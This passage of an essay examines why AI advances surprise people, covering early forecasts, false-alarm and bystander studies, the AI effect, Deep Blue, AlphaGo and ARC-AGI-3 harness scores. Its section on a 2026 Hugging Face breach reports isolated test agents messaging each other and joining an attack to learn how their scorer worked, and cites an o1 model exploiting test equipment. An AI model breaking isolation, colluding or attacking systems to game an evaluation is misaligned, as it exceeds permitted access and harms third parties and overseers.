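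The evidence for a related claim, that people also think more abstractly about *unlikely* events, is weak. Calderon and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two of the original experiments with 115 and 120 participants, several times as many as before, and found no effect. Their result removes an attractive explanation for why sceptics in particular might have had no clear picture of what language models would do, but it does not affect the claim about time.

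### Telling availability from ignorance of the forecasts

The simplest explanation for most people's surprise is that they hadn't heard the forecasts. Availability is worth adding only if people who know the forecasts are still more surprised than they should be.

Steinhardt's reaction to his own contestants' forecast for MATH comes close to showing this. The forecast astonished him, even though he knew the benchmark as well as anyone and had the numbers in front of him. Perhaps he couldn't picture a system that did so well, but the low scores at the time also gave him good reasons to doubt it.

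An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would choose a task that AI can't yet do, randomly assign people to different preparations, record how likely each person thinks AI is to do the task, and measure their surprise if AI later succeeds.

| Preparation | If people lack only the forecast | If availability is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the forecasts and the reasons for them | They give higher probabilities and are less surprised later | They may repeat the numbers but are still very surprised later |
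| Picturing AI doing the task in detail, with no new facts | No change | They give higher probabilities and are less surprised later |
| Watching one striking success by a current model, after reading its full results | No change beyond what the results justify | They give higher probabilities than the results justify |

The second row is the most informative, because it follows Carroll's method and gives people no evidence that could justify changing their minds. Letting people use a model for ten minutes would be more natural, but the results would be harder to interpret, because people would learn something about AI as well as getting a vivid example of it.

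Researchers would also have to ask about surprise within hours or days of the event, before hindsight bias reduces it. They would need a task whose completion is easy to recognise. One of Cotra's tasks, organising a wedding for 100 guests, would work well because most people can picture a wedding.

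## Testing whether past false alarms and other people's calm explain it

A person can hear a forecast and picture the event clearly but still not believe it, perhaps because she knows that people have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and missed their dates. Or she may see that none of her colleagues is excited and conclude that she has no reason to be.

### Predictions that failed

In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down this and many other early predictions and read them in context. Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made some of the boldest.

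| Year | Forecaster | What machines would do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Be world chess champion, and write music that critics value | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | Serve as "a really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Set off an explosive development of science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Leave the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
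| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine | Match the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1970 | Good | Far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity | About 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1978 to 1994, so it receded by two years for every year that passed.

Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence of over-optimism than they seem. Writers often date Simon's claim about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual jobs and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant machines that could replace everyone. Minsky denied making the prediction that *Life* attributed to him, and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and describes a robot as nearly ready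 to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's 1967 statement was optimistic, but in a later interview he recalled sharing a colleague's view that intelligent machines were "four to four hundred years" away. Muehlhauser found no record of anyone saying this before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

### How many researchers shared the optimism

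Most early publications on AI gave no date, and some prominent people expected slow progress. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". On a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day could read print faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

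In the earliest known survey, from 1972, a minority of the 67 British and American computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower percentages for the same survey, but they add up to only 62 and are probably numbers of people.

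The next year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support for the research at all but two universities. American funding for machine translation had already collapsed after a similar report in 1966. Researchers remembered these setbacks, and during the next boom, in the early 1980s, senior researchers held a panel to warn that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". According to Muehlhauser, even that boom was mostly about expert systems, which imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, rather than human-level AI. A collection of published forecasts that he examined contains only three dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

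The collection is a poor sample because 46 of its 65 forecasts come from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied an earlier version in 2012, found that over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

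Muehlhauser did not read the literature systematically either, and he knew how AI research had turned out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, but says he can't be sure the argument would have persuaded him in 1965.

### Whether the failures made people sceptical

Missed dates can make scepticism reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks AI forecasters are equally likely to be good, so that 80% of their predictions come true on time, or bad, so that only 20% do. She therefore gives their first prediction a 50% chance. If the first two both fail, the probability that the forecasters are good falls to

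(0.5 × 0.2²) / (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²) = 5.9%

and she gives the third prediction only a 24% chance. If it comes true, it carries 2.1 bits of surprise for her instead of 1. But her reasoning is sound only if the same kind of people are making the new prediction. The researchers who answered Grace's survey in 2016 were forecasting essays and laundry, and hardly any of them can have been responsible for what Simon said in 1957.

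Some evidence suggests that researchers became more sceptical. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. Of 123 people, 41% said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In 1972, only 42% had expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The 2006 wording was more demanding, though, and the audience included theoreticians as well as people who built AI systems.

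By 2012 this scepticism was much harder to find, at least among people who answered surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median of the 170 answers was 2040. That figure partly reflects the 72 answers from participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, who already took the goal seriously. But even the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050.

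Ten years before ChatGPT, leading researchers were willing to name dates within a working lifetime. The public seems to have been even less put off by past failures, judging by the early dates Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave in 2018.

Past false alarms could still explain the surprise of people who knew that history well, such as older researchers and science journalists, if knowing it led them to ignore new forecasts. A researcher could test this by telling half of a group about earlier forecasts that missed their dates, then showing everyone a current forecast and checking whether that half trusted it less.

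### False alarms about tornadoes and hurricanes

Researchers have studied how false alarms affect people's responses to tornado warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and reported in 2009 that expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning.

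Other studies had different results. Two hurricanes threatened the Carolinas in 1996, and Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the false alarm over the first had little effect on whether people evacuated for the second. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported that, among 4,162 people surveyed in the south-eastern states, a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

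Both Trainor's team and Lim's found that people had little idea of the actual false alarm rate where they lived. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which people keep a rough count of failures and trust the next warning less. Most of ChatGPT's early users seem even less likely to have kept count of failed predictions about AI, which are rare and take decades to fail. The weather studies also measure what people do, and someone can believe a warning without acting on it. At most, these studies make it plausible that false alarms modestly affect people who experience many of them.

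### The smoke-filled room

There is firmer experimental evidence that people take their cue from calm companions. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students. In five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

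If each of three students had acted as students did when alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

so nearly all eight groups should have reported it. Eight groups are not many, but the shortfall is far too large to put down to chance.

Grace (2021) quotes the original paper as saying that the students who stayed in their seats had all decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They did not say afterwards that they had suspected a fire but been too embarrassed to mention it. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

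This matters because calm companions could change what a person thinks the smoke is, in which case the flames will surprise her. But they could also only stop her from speaking up while she still suspects a fire, and then the flames won't surprise her. The students' explanations suggest that their beliefs had changed, though they may have been making excuses.

In a similar experiment with AI, researchers would show people a striking new result, some of them alone and others with two colleagues who shrug at it, and then ask each person privately for a forecast. If the people with colleagues gave lower forecasts, that would mean other people's calm makes them expect less. If both groups gave the same forecasts but fewer of the people with colleagues would repeat theirs aloud, that would mean the calm only keeps them from saying what they expect.

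### Whether AI could have a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI. He notes that people leave a building when the alarm rings, although most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He infers that people who see smoke stay seated because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire, and that an alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that no advance short of AGI will do the same for AI, since people will always be able to argue about what an advance means.

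Yudkowsky supports this with cases of inventors who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. If the inventors could not foresee these advances, people who knew less had little chance of doing so.

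Yudkowsky also describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concludes that the panel had been saying what sounded respectable, without any real model of progress. One of the two answers was a score of 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas, a test of pronouns. That prediction seems to have held, since even the 2019 result that startled Davis was only 75%. The panel may have been silent because two-year forecasts are hard, so their silence doesn't show that their long-range scepticism was only an attempt to sound respectable.

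A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that a forecaster can be right to think an event is far off just before it happens. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before rolling the 1. Wright may have been in a similar position, waiting for an idea that could come at any time. If so, he could have been surprised without being biased or influenced by anyone's calm.

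Grace is willing to accept that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though there was a ringing fire alarm as well as smoke. She suspects that alarms work mostly because they wake people, are painfully loud, or have the authority of a university or fire brigade behind them.

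In her experience, groups usually respond to danger without an alarm going off. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs the air, and their concern grows or fades as they talk. She thinks public concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering grew in much the same way, starting with a few worried people.

Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were the ones making a mistake. Three people who all find the smoke unconvincing have more evidence than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. She is also unsure that fear of looking afraid is the cause. People may dislike standing out in any way, since she finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a gap in a slow airport queue so that everyone can move less often.

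Both essays are about acting on danger, so they bear on surprise only indirectly. If Grace is right that views shift gradually as people talk, expectations should have risen as language models improved. They did, but in her surveys the largest shift in the predicted date for HLMI came only after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had allowed for timelines to shorten and expected people to keep disagreeing about them, so the surveys don't refute him.

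### What people think their colleagues believe

If researchers were surprised because their colleagues seemed calm, they would have underestimated how much progress their colleagues expected. Steinhardt's experience fits this, since AI experts' numerical forecasts were better than his hallway conversations had led him to expect.

Larger surveys point the other way. In the middle of 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing for their own opinions and for their guesses about the rest of the field. One statement said that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that this century might provide, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did. A researcher who took her cue from what she thought her colleagues believed would have expected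 too much of scaling, by their standards, and not too little. (The statement was extreme, however, and someone could reject it and still expect a great deal from larger models.)

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system. Some respondents gave the probability that one would exist by 2034, and then guessed the median answer of each group:

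| | Researchers' median answer | Public's median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 25% | 30% |
| As researchers typically guessed | 50% | 50% |
| As the public typically guessed | 50% | 40% |

Both groups guessed that other people expected more of AI than they did themselves. But many people say 50% when they have no idea, so some of these guesses may not reflect any belief about others.

Dreksler and colleagues asked the remaining respondents for the year by which such a system would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, and the typical respondent guessed her own group's median correctly. The typical guess for the other group was too early. Researchers guessed 2040 for the public, and the public guessed 2035 for researchers. The average guesses were later than 2050, probably because some people named very distant years.

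Subjective experience is different from ability, and neither survey asked about anything like ChatGPT. Still, on the questions researchers have checked, people mostly did not mistake their colleagues for sceptics. The only contrary evidence is Steinhardt's informal impression.

### How a common opinion can sound new

A common opinion can still startle people when somebody says it in public. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers in a department think a program will soon write passable essays, but each would say so only after hearing five others say it. Nobody speaks first, so everyone assumes that hardly anyone agrees. Then a new product prompts five of them to speak, and the other 35 join in. To a visitor, it looks as if 40 people have changed their minds, although they all held this opinion before the product appeared.

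Something like this may have happened with opinions about the dangers of AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, and the most cited authors gave 8%. Yet when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in May 2023 that named extinction as a risk from AI, newspapers treated it as a striking development. The survey's respondents had not had to defend their answers in public. Doing so was easier by 2023, because everyone knew that everyone else had seen ChatGPT. Some of the signatories had also changed their minds recently, so earlier silence was only part of the explanation.

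This can explain why journalists were astonished by what experts said in 2023, but not why experts' own forecasts had been too low. Researchers answered Grace's 2022 survey privately, and the forecasting tournaments rewarded contestants for being right. Neither group gained anything by sounding calm, yet both underestimated language models. Other people's calm could have contributed to those underestimates only by changing what the forecasters believed.

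## Checking how the milestone was redescribed when it arrived

All these explanations assume that people reacted to the same thing forecasters had described, but often they didn't, because commentators redescribe an advance once it arrives. Some say the task never needed intelligence, which makes people's surprise look silly. Others say the advance came from nowhere, which makes the surprise look unavoidable.

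### Making the achievement smaller

The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" in her book *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorb AI's successes, and AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved.

People often quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler says his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version could describe a research field that moves on to new problems, but Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence. They conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence, so no machine could ever meet their standard.

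Hofstadter's view of chess is a good test case because he put it in writing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, and said that unless hindsight was deceiving him, it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

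Hofstadter openly changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the New York Times, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran under the headline *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now ranked music and literature above chess.

Others in the same story had not changed their views. The philosopher John Searle, who had long argued that machines can't think, called chess a trivial game and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Herbert Simon, whose 1957 forecast of a computer champion was decades too early, admitted he had not foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute. He still said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking.

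A crowd can therefore seem to move the goalposts even though hardly anyone in it has changed their mind. While machines play chess badly, reporters may quote people who think the game requires intelligence, and then quote people like Searle once a machine plays well. To show that someone lowered their opinion of a task, we need two statements from that person.

### What people call human after reading about AI

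The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a related idea in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all before ChatGPT came out. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they began by listing 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared half of these, such as using logic and language, and that the other half were distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. Respondents to a survey of 200 people broadly agreed with the division.

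In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or what makes trees remarkable, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than the tree group did. In a later experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but those who read the AI article considered logic just as essential to being human as other participants did. This makes it hard to cite the experiments as proof of the AI effect in Tesler's sense, because they didn't show anyone playing down the machine's achievement. Participants only gave more weight to what machines seemed unable to do. The ratings were also about what makes someone human, and a person could rate love above logic and still think a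 chess program is intelligent.

### When a changed standard is honest

*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written after GPT-4's release, defends people who change their standards once a milestone is reached. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people. Then programs played well by searching through moves, which showed that chess could be separated from general intelligence. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand. The essay likewise treats GPT-4's success in a biology exam as evidence that vast knowledge and shallow reasoning were enough to pass.

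Events after 1997 support the revised view of chess. Deep Blue's technology turned out to have few other uses, as Nielsen (2016) observes in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, and no revolution in computer science followed.

The defence also explains some of the surprise. A person who believes chess requires general intelligence won't expect a machine champion until general intelligence arrives, if it ever does. If programmers find a shortcut, the champion comes much earlier than she expected and proves much less than she thought it would. She can reasonably be both surprised and unimpressed, provided she admits she was wrong about what chess requires.

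But a critic could use this defence to dismiss any achievement. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, offers a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. He agrees that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it could neither pick up a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. But he rejects the more common argument that it only searched "blindly", because any explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and the brain's neurons are presumably not intelligent either.

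Some future machine could meet a standard of breadth, but no computer could meet the standard of being "not just computation," whatever it did. A critic who changes her standard honestly should be able to name a result that would satisfy her. Selmer Bringsjord did so after Deep Blue's victory, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, when he said the true test was the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction.

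### Chess in 1997

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a second match in May 1997. The win came 30 years later than Simon had forecast, and Hofstadter had forecast that it would never happen. It came much earlier than McDermott expected, since he had told his students only a year before that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

McDermott's forecast looks poor in view of the first match. After four games the score was level, according to a column in Science Musings (1996), and Kasparov then won the last two. Deep Blue had therefore taken two points out of six. Under the Elo system, which chess players use to measure strength, a player who is d points weaker should score

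1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. A score of one third corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points, so the machine was already close. The column gives its speed in 1996 as 100 million positions a second, and an essay in the Washington Examiner puts the later figure at 200 million.

Six games is a very small sample, however, and Davis thought Kasparov had won by finding the machine's weaknesses. A teacher could reasonably have concluded in 1996 that Kasparov could do so again.

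Most commentators were relieved when Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, according to Science Musings. When he lost the rematch, newspaper headlines carried the score to millions of people, van Gelder (1997) recalls in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. Within days, McDermott wrote that the loss had shocked the chess world and surprised many computer scientists, and that many people were already rushing to explain that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent.

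### Go in 2016

Soon after the first match in 1996, people were looking for the next test. One technology forecaster in the New York Times story suggested that the "new arbitrary measure" might be Go, a board game that computers still played badly. In January 2016, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history.

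People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought this was at least a decade away. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an analysis published the day before the match with Lee, found the claim much weaker than it sounded. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the question, and the forecasts he could find disagreed:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast of a superhuman Go program | Compared with March 2016 |
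|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in performance | 2011 | Four years | About a year late |
| Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | About ten years | About eight years early |
| Michael Bowling, who led work on computer poker | 2015 | Five years at most | Within his limit |

AlphaGo looked most sudden against Coulom's forecast, but even by that forecast it came about eight years early, not "a decade early". He had expected to wait about ten years and waited about two. If ten years was his median and the chance of a win was the same each year, the probability of a win within two years was 13%, or 3 bits of surprisal. The curve that fitted the 2016 survey's essay forecast gives 6%, or 4 bits. If Bowling was 95% sure of his upper limit, a constant yearly chance gives about 50%, or 1 bit.

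Yamashita's forecast may also look better than it deserves. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita might have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Progress picked up again shortly before DeepMind's announcement, when an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank and a Facebook program improved by two or three ranks in a few months. Both programs used neural networks, as AlphaGo did.

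Brundage argues that any comparison with this trend should allow for the resources behind AlphaGo. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. The Elo rating rose from about 2200 for the smallest version to well over 3000 for the largest, so much of what looked like a sudden advance in method came from added hardware. By the chess formula, a player rated 800 points lower would score about 1% against the stronger player.

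This is a fair correction, though Brundage made it after the victory over Fan Hui. Coulom could not have known in 2014 that Google would spend so much on a board game, but he could have given some probability to a large company trying. Brundage cites a report that game AI experts who met about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress.

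Brundage also made a forecast that could have proved wrong. He extrapolated DeepMind's figures to the longer thinking time of the match with Lee, found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, and gave it "a very good chance" of winning. Lee saw his chances differently and said after the first game, "I was very surprised," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*.

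Someone who knew the methods could take the January result calmly. Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters researching the search technique that Go programs use, called it very impressive but not surprising, even though his news feed was full of "Holy shit" reactions. Over a longer period, the progress was not abrupt. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, almost half a century before AlphaGo.

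### Two scores on one day

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

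*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports both scores, each from a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information carries over between moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

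The press often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness, which made the advance look more sudden than it was. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, admits that the site had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The article's title understates the advance, because the new model added 55 points with no change of harness.

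Five weeks before Astra came out, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect too. ARC Prize replies that a shared harness allows fair comparisons between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using that harness.

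OpenAI's setup is closer to how people use its products, while ARC Prize's is better for comparing models. Anyone who had read OpenAI's July post had good reason to expect a much higher score with the adapter, and so less reason to be amazed by 99.9%.

People can solve every game, but a typical person may still score below 100% because the score also depends on how few actions a player takes. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

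Forecasts made before September suggest a moderate surprise. On 17 June, Manifold's small prediction market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a verified 50% score at 15% before July and 52% before January 2027. If the chance rose evenly between those dates, the chance of reaching 50% by 3 September was about 28%, a surprisal of 1.8 bits. ARC Prize had made the scoring more generous in April, so earlier forecasts concerned a harder test. A milestone on the first ARC benchmark had also come sooner than forecast. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had a median forecast of July 2026, from only four people, and resolved in December 2024.

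It is less clear that ARC Prize moved the goalposts. In April it published the results of its tests on people in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, with the comment, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, after Astra had all but completed the benchmark with the adapter, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. These statements are compatible, because failing the test can show that a system lacks a human ability, while passing it shows only that the system has that one ability. ARC Prize says it made this clear at the launch. It also admits that it wrongly predicted AI would need more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

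### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave its account in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same month, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

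Parts of this had been described in written warnings. OpenAI's system card for its o1 models described a hacking exercise in 2024 in which the intended target failed to start, but the model got the answer anyway through a weakness in the test's own equipment. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a safety team discovers in January 2027 that a company's newest model could hack into servers by itself if it escaped. Neither the system card's warning about behaviour nor the scenario's dated forecast about ability predicted hundreds of agents working together or gave a probability, so we can't calculate how surprising the attack should have been.

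How well these warnings seem to fit the attack depends on how one describes it. Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack" in an August headline, and AFP's headline said that nearly 700 agents had "coordinated" it. Those words suggest machines turning on people, which would be new. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An AI system going outside a test to do better at it is much closer to what OpenAI had described in 2024, though the scale was new under either description.

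Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, but this doesn't show that he was surprised, because a senator can also investigate something he has long feared. The security employee who stressed how suddenly the models' abilities had arrived worked for OpenAI, and so may have had a reason to describe them that way while the company was under investigation.

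When OpenAI launched Astra, it described a new test based on the incident. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI was promoting a new model and designed the test after the incident. Still, if Sol's figure is right, the behaviour was common enough that a similar test before July would probably have revealed it.

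By September the attack was already affecting what people expected. On launch day, Willison wrote that Astra was "unsurprisingly" very strong at security tasks, given what had happened at Hugging Face.

### Why the press sounds more surprised than people are

Journalists have to choose what to report, and the unexpected makes a better story. The Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge included unexpectedness in their 1965 list of the features that turn events into news. Their list was largely theoretical, but a preference for the unexpected would make surprise look more common than it was. Suppose an advance astonishes 20 of 100 researchers, and a reporter who talks to all of them quotes half of the astonished ones but only a tenth of the others. She will quote ten astonished researchers and eight calm ones, so about 56% of the people she quotes are astonished, compared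 with 20% of the people she interviewed.

The cases above show traces of this. The most repeated forecast for Go was the one that made the victory look earliest, and Irpan's calm reaction appeared on his own blog. McDermott notes that the New York Times printed his measured article about Deep Blue under a "more flamboyant title". With Astra, people spread the most striking comparison available, 99.9% against 7.8%, although it was the wrong one.

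These are examples I would expect from selective reporting, but they can't show how common it is.

Some reporters did not choose the more dramatic account. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower score first on the day of the launch, and Willison reported both scores. But a reader who judges how surprised people felt by the general tone of the coverage will usually overestimate it.

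### Comparing the two wordings

The remedy is to compare the original forecast with the description used when the milestone arrived. The task, the conditions, the people the machine had to match and the date should be the same in both. If the forecaster also wrote what success would prove, as Hofstadter did, the comparison should include that. Finding the original can take some effort, and Brundage, reviewing his own forecasts at the end of 2016, complained that tracking them all down had been a pain.

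Suppose a newspaper writes that forecasters gave AI a 16% chance of beating people at ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and that Astra did it in September. The 16% figure is real and comes from a copy of Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* dated 1 May. But the question required a score at or above the human baseline, as evaluated by the benchmark's creators, and one trader took that baseline to be "literally 100%".

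On that reading, Astra missed narrowly with the adapter and by a wide margin on the standard harness. If the baseline instead means the number of actions a typical person needs, Astra surpassed it, according to ARC Prize, though only with the adapter. The newspaper's event therefore has a surprisal of at least 2.6 bits on the second reading and hasn't happened yet on the first.
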